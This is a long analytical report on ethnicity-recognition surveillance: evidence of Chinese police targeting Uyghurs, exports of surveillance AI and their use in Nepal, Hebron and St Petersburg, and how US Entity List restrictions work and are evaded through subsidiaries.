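The best public evidence of a classifier in use comes from The New York Times, which reported in April 2019 that Chinese police were using face recognition that "looks exclusively for Uighurs based on their appearance" and stores a record of their movements. The headline, which Healy cites, refers to 500,000 face scans in one month. The same person can be scanned many times, and a scan doesn't necessarily lead to a stop or an arrest, so it's impossible to tell from this figure how many people the police went on to question.

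Evidence that police use surveillance systems against Uyghurs is much stronger, but in most of it police identify ethnicity from records or by sight. In a second investigation, in May 2019, The New York Times found that Xinjiang's authorities used large numbers of security staff to make minorities submit to monitoring while generally ignoring Han residents. Human Rights Watch analysed the phone app that officers use with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang's police database. Officers use the app to collect personal details, down to a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The system links these details to the person's identity card number and prompts officers to investigate people it flags.

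ICIJ's *Uighur repression 'turbocharged by technology,' confidential documents show* reports that Human Rights Watch also obtained a list of 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, whom the platform had flagged. The list connects a police data system to detention, which product pages and tenders cannot do, but it does not show that a camera was ever used to detect anyone's ethnicity.

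A 2025 Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune, describes how administrators in Xinjiang rated people as high, medium or low risk. They often used 100-point scores and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. An administrator could read a person's age and ethnicity from their identity card.

Buying equipment also does not guarantee that it works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found surveillance purchases across China, from the largest cities to small villages, but described the coordination of these systems as "partial at best" and their efficacy as uncertain. Some of the police forces that specified Uyghur recognition probably never used it, or stopped using it after a while.

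### Purchasing records and language tools since 2025

The newest evidence of demand, which doesn't depend on IPVM, is the purchasing records that Kondi studied. They show police bureaus in all four regions acquiring AI-based biometric technology. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of records at 346,298, the latest from January 2026, and lists some of the official terms used in the searches, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". An alarm for anyone who isn't Han would also cover Tibetans and Mongolians.

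The Associated Press also found that in 2019 the American computer maker Dell advertised a "military-grade" laptop for Chinese police, made with Yitu, that had "all-race recognition". This could mean software that labels people by race, or face recognition that works equally well on everyone. Yitu helped write a standard with skin colour categories, which makes the first reading plausible but doesn't prove it. The Denver Gazette reported that Dell told the agency it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with American export controls.

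Chinese institutions are also building tools to monitor what minorities write and say. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the state is developing, and in some cases testing, AI that analyses public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The state is paying for this work because commercial models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, handle these languages badly, given their small markets.

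A national laboratory founded in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing collects text, pictures, emoticons and videos that people post online. It aims to build a platform that detects sensitive topics, tracks their spread and issues early warnings. On its website, the laboratory justifies the work as protection against people who spread false information to undermine ethnic unity.

A tool that reads only Uyghur mostly monitors Uyghurs, so it doesn't need an ethnic label either. The police could put whoever wrote a flagged post on a watchlist and use ordinary face recognition to find them on the street. That would be simple to set up, but Ryan and colleagues document research and purchases, not a working connection to street cameras. The closest thing to a link is a paper on a Tibetan-language AI system that a Hikvision engineer wrote with researchers from another Minzu University centre.

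### The Chinese government's denial

China's Foreign Ministry called the report on the Huawei and Megvii test "purely slander". In a fax to the American broadcaster CNBC, it said that face recognition in public places helps prevent crime, that China goes no further than countries in America and Europe, and that the measures are "not targeting any particular ethnic groups". Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* reported that China's embassy in Washington said the same about cameras in Xinjiang.

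Parts of this are correct. The published standards apply to all 56 groups, and identity cards record the ethnicity of Han citizens too. Privacy International, a campaign group, told Context that police in New York, Italy and New Zealand had also sought technology to filter faces by race or ethnicity. No public document proves that the Huawei and Megvii alarm ever ran in a police station.

But the denial doesn't explain why the ministry's draft offered only two options, Uyghur and non-Uyghur, which can't distinguish among 56 ethnic groups. Nor does it explain why a court in Yulin or a housing project in Suqian, both far from Xinjiang, needed to identify Uyghurs by face. To support its position, the government could publish the final standard and say what became of the 12 projects.

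### How much rests on IPVM

IPVM found the Hikvision listing, the Huawei and Megvii report, the Dahua and Uniview kits, the patents, the draft standard and the 12 tenders. About 25 of the 31 references in Healy's 2021 report are to IPVM's own articles. Stories by the BBC, Context and Biometric Update about the patents, the standards and Dahua are mostly based on the same findings, so they add company replies and expert comment but little independent confirmation.

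Huawei, however, acknowledged both the test and its patent application, and SenseTime and Megvii acknowledged theirs. The companies dispute what the documents mean but not that they exist. Readers depend more on IPVM's screenshots and translations for deleted files, although the Internet Archive holds a copy of the Hikvision camera page.

IPVM is funded by fees from more than 15,000 subscribers and takes no advertising. It also writes as a campaigner, and Hikvision has accused it of bias, of cyberbullying and, in a complaint to the US Congress, of undisclosed lobbying. IPVM says it reviewed its contacts with officials and has no duty to register as a lobbyist.

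Its record on details is good but not perfect. It first reported that Uniview had co-written six police standards with ethnicity or skin colour fields, and later corrected this to two. It also mistook the name of a Uniview product for a county in Tibet, and so reported that a police project in Hunan was in Tibet. Healy's 2021 report describes the Shenzhen standard as a Xinjiang one, an error the 2022 paper corrects. None of these errors changes the overall picture, but all three made the case look stronger than it was.

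The corporate documents are also getting old. Most date from 2017 to 2020, before the companies learned that outsiders were reading their websites. A firm whose product page no longer mentions Uyghurs may have dropped the function, or may now describe it only to police customers. Tenders are a partial substitute, since officials have to publish at least some of them, but Healy notes that those for most surveillance projects in Xinjiang are unavailable.

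## Sales abroad and their use against ethnic minorities

Chinese firms sell surveillance AI to most of the world's large economies. Public evidence of foreign governments using this equipment against ethnic minorities exists for far fewer places, and those cases mostly involve ordinary cameras, face matching and police work. There is no publicly confirmed case of a company selling a working ethnicity classifier to another country's police.

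### What the trade data show

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, has the most thorough count of sales. It covers deals in face recognition AI announced from 2008 to 2021. The economists started with the 1,300 references behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They used software to extract the exporter, importer, year and company from each source, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 of the references described a deal. The team then applied the same method to the websites and press coverage of every firm in the report, and to the 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database.

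The dataset covers 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215, so other countries made more than 70%. Among the 100 biggest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57, a proportionally larger lead than in the number of deals.

China exports a lot of everything, so the count alone doesn't show anything special about surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries and each technology they estimated

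link = β0 + β1 × China + β2 × AI + β3 × (China × AI) + controls

where *link* is 1 if the first country sold that technology to the second, and 0 if it didn't. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The coefficient β3 measures how much bigger China's edge over other exporters is in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. It works like difference-in-differences, except that the comparison runs across technologies and not over time.

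After adjusting for the distance between trading partners and the size of their economies, researchers found that China was no more likely than other countries to export the other technologies they studied, but its edge in surveillance AI was 47 percentage points larger. The United States came second, more than 10 points behind.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact number. Customs statistics have no code for AI, so the AI links come from company announcements, while the other links come from customs records. The customs categories are also rough proxies for frontier technology, since one of them covers steam turbines.

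Chinese and American sellers also differ in who buys from them. The average mature democracy in the data made 1.6 deals with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 and 0.8. Relative to its exports of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference.

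The paper also reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI in general, but this is relative to their imports of other frontier technologies. They made fewer deals in total than mature democracies, 8.5 per country against 18.2. After the same adjustments, they were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import another frontier technology from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI.

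American companies' withdrawal probably does not fully explain these customers' tilt toward Chinese suppliers. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) restricted such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. The tilt also appears in earlier deals, though it is smaller and less certain.

The third finding is that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest, which Beraja and colleagues measured by counting news reports of protests, violence, threats and similar events. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was about 7 percentage points higher, or nearly 10 with more controls. The standard errors are about half as large as these estimates, so the true effect could be much smaller. They found no rise in the years before the unrest, in mature democracies or in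 imports from the United States, and they see this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. That is plausible, but police contracts take time to negotiate, and yearly data can't show whether talks began before or after the first protest.

The database can't show whether buyers used the technology for ethnic profiling, because it records deals between countries and not whom the buyer watched. A weak democracy that buys cameras after riots may be watching students, an opposition party, a minority or traffic. Contract values were available for only about 5% of the deals, so a pilot project counts as much as a citywide system. The data stop in 2021, two years after the United States put Hikvision and others on the Entity List, and the analysis compares countries rather than firms. It therefore can't show whether the blacklist reduced any firm's exports.

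### Nepal

Evidence that the equipment is used against minorities has to come from reporting in the places where it ends up. The Associated Press published the fullest account of such use outside China in December 2025, describing how Nepal's police watch Tibetan refugees. Its reporters used thousands of Nepali procurement documents, leaked government and company files, and interviews with more than 40 people.

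The first cameras at Boudhanath, a Buddhist shrine in Kathmandu at the centre of Tibetan life there, went up in 2012, officially to deter crime. In 2013 a Tibetan monk set himself on fire in front of the shrine, and police added 35 night vision cameras. Rupak Shrestha, a professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada who has studied surveillance in Nepal, told the agency that the Chinese embassy worked closely with the police. Officers received special training to use the cameras, spot possible symbols of the Free Tibet movement and anticipate dissent. This training is the most direct evidence of ethnic targeting in the case, and it taught officers what to look for without using software that labels faces.

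Also in 2013, Nepali officers drove to a Tibetan border town to collect a $5.5 million police radio system, a gift from China made by Hytera, a partly state-owned Chinese company. A retired officer who made the trip said that Nepal had first considered American equipment, and only for its two biggest cities. Hytera's system cost a fraction of the price, but China also wanted coverage near the Tibetan border. Nepal agreed, and installed it in a district with a key road that Tibetan refugees use. A police envoy from the Chinese embassy then regularly visited police headquarters with company brochures and asked whether the Nepalis wanted anything. China later donated tens of millions of dollars in police aid and equipment, including a school for Nepal's Armed Police Force, and hundreds of Nepali officers trained in China.

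Uniview supplied the cameras for Kathmandu's first safe city project in 2016. They covered main roads first, then tourist areas, religious sites and government buildings, and some could follow a person automatically. According to the agency, Uniview also develops cameras that track ethnic groups such as Uyghurs and Tibetans, but its account does not show that the Kathmandu cameras had that function. Today nearly all of Nepal's cameras are Chinese, and many come with face recognition. A template for government tenders requires cameras to support Hik-Connect, a Hikvision service that relies on Amazon's cloud.

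Most of Kathmandu's cameras feed into a police building a few blocks from the Chinese embassy. A photograph in a Nepali newspaper shows a sign beneath the monitors there: "With the compliments of the Ministry of Public Security of China."

Sonam Tashi, a former activist, said that before sensitive dates police pick up Tibetans they consider likely to protest. These dates include 10 March, the anniversary of the 1959 Tibetan uprising, and 6 July, the Dalai Lama's birthday. In 2018 Nepal's police magazine confirmed that the force was building a system to identify likely protesters in advance and arrest them. Neither source shows that police used cameras to select any particular detainee. In a community this small, police probably know many of the activists by name and could detain them without face recognition. Cameras do make it easier to find these activists and to see who has joined them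 since the previous year.

Surveillance also changes how Tibetans in Nepal behave. A Tibetan café owner said that "you can only be Tibetan in private". *Under watch by Chinese tech, the Tibetan community in Nepal* (Shrestha, Kang and Ghosal, 2025) describes men in the refugee settlements who draw their curtains before they speak, and prayer rooms that stay locked.

Nepal's Tibetan population has fallen from more than 20,000 to half that or less. It would be wrong to put the whole fall down to cameras. Two other policies are at work, and neither depends on exported equipment in Kathmandu:

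- **The border.** Thousands of Tibetans once reached Nepal each year, and now fewer than ten do. China has sealed its side with fences, sensors and drones, and an observation dome on Chinese soil overlooks the Nepali town of Lo Manthang. The two countries also coordinate patrols and returns.
- **Documents.** Tibetans without refugee cards can't open a bank account, work legally or leave the country. Tashi's ten-year-old son, born in Nepal, has no paper showing that he is either a refugee or a citizen, which the agency attributes to Chinese pressure.

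The Tibetan government in exile blames the collapse in arrivals on tight border controls, Nepal's warmer relations with China and "unprecedented surveillance". Nobody has estimated how much each contributed. Border controls probably explain most of the fall, since people stopped at the border never reach the cameras in Kathmandu. Cameras and a lack of papers better explain why people already in Nepal leave.

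It is unclear whether China sees the footage. Dalha's *Nepal, Belt and Road to Big Brother* tells of a travel guide from Tibet who visited Boudhanath and several monasteries. When he got home, police questioned him and he denied going. They then showed him photographs of himself at the sites, along with the times of his visits, and took away his passport and guide's licence. Dalha works for the Tibet Policy Institute, which campaigns on the issue, and the account relies on one witness, whose name was changed. Even if the account is accurate, the photographs could have come from an informant or a phone.

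China's Foreign Ministry denied working with Nepal to watch Tibetans and called the claim "sheer fabrication driven by ulterior motives". Nepal's government, Uniview and Hytera didn't reply. The denial doesn't address whether China supplied equipment to the police, which the sign under the monitors makes hard to dispute. But a gift of equipment doesn't prove joint surveillance.

### Hebron and East Jerusalem

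Police in Nepal watch a minority through a network that covers everyone, whereas Israel's military has built face recognition around one group, Palestinians, from the start. Amnesty International (2023) reported that a system named Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank, and adds them to large databases without their consent. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the findings, *OPT* (2023), the authorities use such systems only on Palestinians.

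Like any watchlist, Red Wolf works without an ethnicity classifier. Soldiers help fill its database through a phone app called Blue Wolf. Two soldiers stationed in Hebron in 2020 told Amnesty International that the app ranked units by how many Palestinians they had registered, and that commanders gave the top battalion a prize. An activist from the city said that once a soldier has scanned a face and seen the file, "suddenly their behavior towards us changes".

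In occupied East Jerusalem, Amnesty found growing use of face recognition alongside a dense camera network, especially after protests and near Israeli settlements. It traced cameras there to two foreign manufacturers, Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security. But it couldn't say for certain which companies were involved in Red Wolf, the face-matching system used at checkpoints, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Although the evidence links the two manufacturers only to the cameras, Amnesty's full report, *Automated Apartheid*, has a section on their human rights responsibilities.

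European governments have little say over what Hikvision sells to Israel, but they have jurisdiction over TKH, which is Dutch. Even so, an ordinary security camera is about the hardest item in the chain to restrict, because thousands of shops use the same model.

### Ethnicity functions from Russian and Western developers

Some non-Chinese companies have also written software that labels ethnicity. In 2021, IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* found the function in documents from four companies that supply the Russian government.

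AxxonSoft, which makes video management software, had a guide that listed "Mongoloid", "Negroid", "Caucasoid" and "East Indian" as categories for faces. The company said it had inadvertently integrated this classification function from other companies' face recognition engines, and removed it as contrary to its ethics. It later named the suppliers as Tevian and VisionLabs. VisionLabs said it used its race estimator to check that face recognition worked equally well across groups, and "did not sell a single license". If both companies are right, the code reached AxxonSoft's product without anyone buying it separately.

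NtechLab, whose software analyses more than 100,000 cameras in Moscow, also said that its ethnicity labelling served to avoid bias and that it had never delivered the function to a customer. Tevian said that customers rarely used ethnicity labelling, which was mostly a "check mark" in a list of features, but that it didn't know which of its partners used the function. It doubted that police could use it to pick out minorities, because the categories were too broad and the precision too low. It added that police with everyone's photograph on file would do better with plain face recognition.

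IPVM and Reuters couldn't confirm that Russian police used any of the four products.

Western companies have also been linked to ethnicity recognition software. The Guardian's *Chinese security firm advertises ethnicity recognition technology while facing UK ban* (2022) described a Hikvision brochure aimed at British and other European customers. The brochure offered optional profiling by "gender, race/ethnicity, age" through FaiceTech, a British startup, for uses such as shop security and border control. Hikvision's website also cited an Italian company as offering racial profiling. Voice of America's *Chinese Surveillance Firm Selling Cameras With 'Skin Color Analytics'* (2023) reports that in the United States, the cosmetics company Revlon used software from the startup Kairos to study how customers of different ethnic groups use make-up. Unlike the Hikvision examples, this is a case of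 actual use, but it was for market research and within one country.

Dahua has come closest to offering such a function openly in Europe. In July 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua was selling cameras with "skin color analytics" in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Dahua's software guide listed the possible values as "yellow", "black" and "white". The company called general categories of skin colour "a basic feature of a smart security solution", like height or hair colour, and said they were consistent with its promise not to target any single group. Charles Rollet, who co-wrote the report, pointed out that darkness or shadow can cause the camera to misclassify skin colour. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch doubted that the function was legal under European data protection law. IPVM showed that the cameras were on sale, but not that any European customer had bought one and turned the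 function on.

Maye and Rollet's *Dahua Race and Skin Color Analytic Cameras* also reports that the specifications of four Dahua models included "race". The Los Angeles Times (2021) published screenshots of a consumer-facing Dahua platform that showed some users a "race" filter.

### St Petersburg

The clearest case of a police-linked ethnicity classifier operating outside China is in St Petersburg. In February 2025 the city announced that it had bought licences for "ethnic recognition" on 8,000 cameras. Oleg Kapitanov, who heads the city's committee on relations between ethnic groups, said the software would help prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension, according to Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* (2025). Hostility to migrants had grown after the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, which the authorities blamed on men from Tajikistan.

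St. Petersburg has since put the system into use. Igor Nikonov, a deputy head of the city's information technology committee, said that about 50,000 cameras could now distinguish six "races and nationalities". The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the "ethnic affiliation" of passersby* lists some of the categories: people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia, Europeans, and people of African descent. The cameras show where members of a group gather, and police then decide what to do. The system is also meant to find overcrowded flats that serve as migrants' registered addresses. *Surveillance of the population*, a report by the European Union Agency for Asylum, dates the 50,000 figure to August 2025 and puts the city's total at 102,000 cameras.

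Officials haven't published any test of the software's accuracy, and Nikonov promised crime-solving statistics only for the end of that year. Even software that identified ethnicity perfectly would count a Russian citizen with Kazakh parents as a likely migrant, because citizenship isn't visible on camera. About a fifth of Russia's people aren't ethnic Russians. In 2021 AxxonSoft said its suppliers had told it that their engines couldn't tell Central Asian migrants from local citizens.

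*Cameras in St. Petersburg Learn to Recognize Up to Six Types* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that Kapitanov has described the system as a statistical tool. Statistical use is still risky, because weak software is better at counting than at picking out individuals. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. In a district where 5% of passers-by belong to a group, it labels 14% of passers-by as members. In a district where 20% belong, it labels 26%. Both figures are too high, but police could still use them to work out which district has the larger share of the group and raid it.

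Russia's own Presidential Human Rights Council called the plan degrading, and its chairman, Valery Fadeev, pointed out that Russian passports don't record ethnicity. ADC Memorial (2025), a human rights group, called the plan discriminatory profiling aimed at migrants.

The licence contract, worth 38.4 million roubles, went to a Russian company, Hitech-Integratsiya. Biometric Update's *St. Petersburg plans to introduce ethnicity recognition to monitor migrants* describes the vendor as unidentified, and no public account names the software's developer, which could be one of the four companies that IPVM examined, another Russian firm or a foreign one. St Petersburg's purchase is therefore confirmed, and officials say the software works, but there is no confirmation that it was exported to Russia.

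| Function | Known buyer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Six-group recognition, developer unknown | City of St Petersburg | Evidence that the software crossed a border; any accuracy test |
| Kairos ethnicity analysis | Revlon | Any police use |
| Dahua skin colour analytics in Europe | None named | A customer who turned it on |
| Hikvision and FaiceTech profiling | None named | A sale |
| Ethnicity labels from four Russian companies | None named | A sale; VisionLabs and NtechLab deny any |
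| Uniview ethnicity tracking | Kathmandu bought Uniview cameras | Evidence that those cameras had the function |

The lack of a confirmed export may be partly because few researchers have searched importing countries' police tenders as closely as the Chinese tenders, standards and software kits in which China's ethnicity functions were found. Demand abroad is also likely to be low, because a classifier trained to tell Uyghurs from Han is useless to a police force in Kenya or Peru. A foreign buyer would need broad categories like Dahua's three skin colours, or software trained on its own population, and for most purposes a watchlist or a few well-placed cameras would be cheaper.

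### How the equipment arrives

Most of this equipment reaches other countries through ordinary trade. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* reports that Hikvision sells in 155 countries and regions and has 66 sales and service offices abroad. An October 2021 scan of internet addresses found 4.8 million Hikvision and 1.5 million Dahua camera networks outside China (Uyghur Human Rights Project, 2023). The great majority presumably guard shops, homes and offices. Software spreads even more easily. Dahua's development kit, which included its code for Uyghurs, was free to download until an engineer, Serge Bazanski, drew attention to it in 2020, so anyone could have taken a copy without a contract or a customs form.

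When equipment is a gift, the donor can decide what gets installed. China donated the radios to Nepal and got the border coverage it wanted. Such cases may not be typical. Beraja and colleagues found no link between how much Chinese aid a country receives and how much Chinese surveillance AI it imports. Direct financing, the category most like a loan for a camera system, came closest to showing one. An increase of one standard deviation in direct financing was associated with a 3.6-percentage-point higher chance of a deal, but the standard error was 2.1 points, so this is weak evidence. Aid statistics may also omit equipment that one police ministry gives another.

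When police buy a whole system at once, they most often do so through a safe city contract. Of China's 250 recorded deals, 158 were for smart city technology, a broader category that includes safe city projects. One example is a 2015 Huawei safe city project in Laos. When a single contract covers cameras, network, storage, analysis software and a command centre, an ethnicity setting is at most one line in a long specification. The supplier can also add the setting in an update after any official review of the sale has ended.

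Relabelling, or selling a manufacturer's product under another company's brand, hides who made it. IPVM's *Dahua Overview* notes that Dahua sells through numerous relabellers in the West. In 2021 IPVM found that ADI, an American distributor, had begun selling relabelled Dahua equipment containing Huawei chips without disclosing it. A buyer trying to avoid Dahua can therefore end up with its cameras, and an inspector who checks only the brand name can miss them.

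When developers sell through local integrators, it is hard to tell who uses the software. AxxonSoft sells entirely through partners and told IPVM that it had no direct access to information about end users. Tevian doesn't deal with end customers either. Trade data can also miss the final user, so Beraja and colleagues included sales to private companies, which often pass imported equipment on to the government. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it never sold an ethnicity function to any police force, even if an integrator it has never heard of has switched one on for the police.

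Buyers often repurpose surveillance equipment after it is installed. Kathmandu's police put up their first cameras at Boudhanath to fight crime, and Moscow's metro introduced face recognition for paying fares before police used it to find protesters. St Petersburg added its classifier to an existing safe city network, which will reach 118,000 cameras by the end of 2026, according to Fontanka's *Петербургу понадобится ещё 7 лет, чтобы камеры смогли охватить весь город* (2026). Under the original contract, which covered 8,000 cameras, adding the classifier cost about 4,800 roubles ($54) per camera. The city could add it without the camera manufacturers' agreement or knowledge.

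## How US blacklists cut firms off from suppliers and investors

The US government's main tool against surveillance companies is the Entity List, which cuts a firm off from American suppliers. Other lists keep American investors away from a firm, and the harshest can shut it out of the dollar-based financial system.

### How a firm gets on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides every listing. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets any of these departments propose a name. The committee normally has 30 days to vote after the chair circulates the proposal, and a majority is enough. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

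A vote to blacklist a firm doesn't guarantee that it will be listed. Stan (2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than criminal proof, and the firm gets no hearing first. When BIS listed Uniview in December 2024, the company complained that no American agency had ever investigated it, according to Yicai Global's *US Decision to Blacklist Uniview Is Groundless, Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Says*. Even if that is true, it wouldn't mean the listing broke the rules.

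Human rights cases rest on the foreign policy half of the test. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, argued in court that the law didn't allow such listings. It lost its appeal in 2022, when the court held that adding human rights violators to the list "falls comfortably within" the Commerce Department's powers. In March 2023, BIS added the protection of human rights "throughout the world" to the regulation through *Additions to the Entity List* (2023), published in the Federal Register. BIS said the change confirmed an existing position, citing listing rules from 2012 and 2014 that mentioned human rights abuse.

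### What needs a licence

Once a firm is on the list, exporters need a licence to send it items covered by the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use items. For the firms that BIS listed in October 2019, the requirement covers every such item, from processors to office software. It applies whether the firm is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, and exporters can't use the exceptions that often let them skip a licence. For most items, BIS applies a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to show why it should approve the sale. It reviews a few kinds of item case by case, such as medical products and consumer goods that protect against chemical or biological agents.

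The regulations also reach some goods made abroad, through two tests. One looks at American content:

share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign product

If the share of controlled content is above 25%, the product falls under the regulations when it goes to China. Content is controlled if it would need a licence for export to China regardless of the buyer. Many ordinary commercial chips need no such licence, so they don't count towards the share.

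The other test is how the product was made. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item with no American parts can fall under the regulations if its maker used certain American technology, software or machines. The general version of this rule covers only fairly sensitive items, so it usually excludes ordinary camera chips. BIS applies stricter versions to selected firms, which it marks with footnotes on the list. In October 2022 it added one of these footnotes to 28 listed organizations, including Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime's Beijing company.

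Suppose that several suppliers want to sell parts to a listed Chinese camera maker:

| Part | Test | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| $12 of ordinary American chips | Made in the United States | Yes |
| Japanese camera module worth $40, with $12 of controlled American chips | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% | Yes |
| The same module, but only $4 of the chips are controlled | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% | No |
| Taiwanese processor with no American parts, made on American machines | Foreign direct product rule | Usually not, but yes if the buyer has a footnote like Dahua's |

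An ordinary American chip that can't be shipped on its own to a listed camera maker may still reach it inside a Japanese module. If an unlisted distributor places the order, the listing has no effect unless the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the order is for a listed firm.

### Who is on the list, and why

Huawei went on the list in May 2019, but for allegedly violating American sanctions on Iran. The first large group of Xinjiang cases followed on 9 October 2019, when BIS added 28 organizations. Twenty were police organizations: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 municipal and county bureaus, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies: Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, the security technology firm Yixin, and Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones and computers.

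The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the same reason for listing all 28 entities, which is that they were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. BIS described the police as engaging in this conduct and the companies as enabling it. It published no evidence about any single company and didn't mention ethnicity classifiers, so a reader can't tell which product or contract led BIS to list Megvii, or what Megvii would have to stop doing to be removed.

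In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security added nine more organisations on much the same grounds, and also cited forced labour. Its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) describes seven of them as companies that enabled the abuses, including the face recognition firms CloudWalk, Intellifusion and IS'Vision, and the video surveillance company NetPosa with its subsidiary SenseNets. The other two were a textile company and the Institute of Forensic Science, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security.

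The March 2023 rule added five small Hikvision subsidiaries by name, almost three and a half years after BIS listed their parent. All five have "Haishi" in their names and were set up for local projects. Four are in counties of southern Xinjiang, including one in Moyu County, the site of the mosque camera project, and the fifth is in Urumqi, the regional capital.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Uniview to the Entity List in December 2024, five years after Uniview's two larger rivals. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) cites surveillance aimed at the general population, Uyghurs and other minorities as the reason. BIS also listed Beijing Zhongdun, a supplier to China's police, and the Russian developers NtechLab and Tevian. Both Russian companies had written software that labels ethnicity, but BIS listed them because the Russian government used their face recognition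 to track peaceful protesters.

With Uniview's addition, all six companies that come up repeatedly in the evidence on Xinjiang are on the list, though SenseTime is only partly covered.

### Getting off the list

A listed firm can ask the committee to remove it. Every member department has to agree, so any one of them can block the removal, although the decision can go up to the President, as it can when a firm is added. The committee's decision is final within the agency.

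BIS has removed at least one company from its blacklist for changing its conduct. In February 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network monitoring equipment, because Egypt's government had used its products to monitor and censor the web. Sandvine then reformed its governance and business practices in consultation with American officials, and BIS removed it that October. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, called this proof that the list can "shape corporate behavior in favor of human rights". The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms, but warned in *Proceed with caution* (2024) that Sandvine had yet to show lasting improvement and that the case shouldn't become a precedent for removing companies too early.

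Hikvision would find it hard to get off the blacklist the way Sandvine did. Sandvine could drop an abusive foreign customer and keep its other business, but Hikvision's most important customers include Chinese police, and the Chinese state controls the company. No Chinese camera or face recognition company blacklisted over Xinjiang is publicly known to have been removed because it changed its conduct.

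The best-known removal from the Xinjiang group was a diplomatic trade. BIS delisted the Institute of Forensic Science in November 2023 because its listing was blocking Chinese cooperation against fentanyl, according to *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023). A Commerce official later told Congress that China had been unwilling to cooperate until the institute came off the list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. The trade may have been a good one for the United States, where fentanyl was part of an overdose crisis killing more than 100,000 people a year. But it also gave other listed bodies reason to think that Beijing could negotiate their removal without any change in Xinjiang.

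### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

The Entity List applies to the legal entity BIS names, but not automatically to its parent or sister companies. SenseTime used this to argue that most of its group was free to buy American goods.

SenseTime's 2019 entry gave only the name "Sense Time". In June 2020 BIS replaced it with Beijing Sensetime Technology Development, a subsidiary, and kept "Sense Time" as an alias. BIS changed Hikvision's entry in the same way, but there it named the group's parent company. SenseTime's lawyers concluded that the restrictions applied only to the Beijing subsidiary, and SenseTime told investors in its 2021 share prospectus that the blacklisting had caused no "material adverse impact" on its business.

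Axios' *Scoop*, based on findings by IPVM, reported details that cast doubt on how separate the Beijing company was from the rest of the group. The Beijing company owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime described as material to its business. The copyright notice on the group's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but named Shanghai SenseTime by the day the company filed its prospectus that August. These details don't make the legal argument wrong, since BIS could have listed the other companies by name. A spokesperson said only that BIS keeps reviewing whether to add parties.

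In September 2025 BIS tried a more general solution. Its affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any non-US company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If one listed firm owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the company is covered. Under such a rule, BIS would not have had to find Hikvision's majority-owned project companies in Xinjiang one at a time.

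The rule would have had much less effect on SenseTime, because it extends only from a blacklisted firm to the companies that firm owns. The blacklisted company, Beijing SenseTime, is a subsidiary, so the rule would not have covered its parent or any sister companies that Beijing SenseTime doesn't own.

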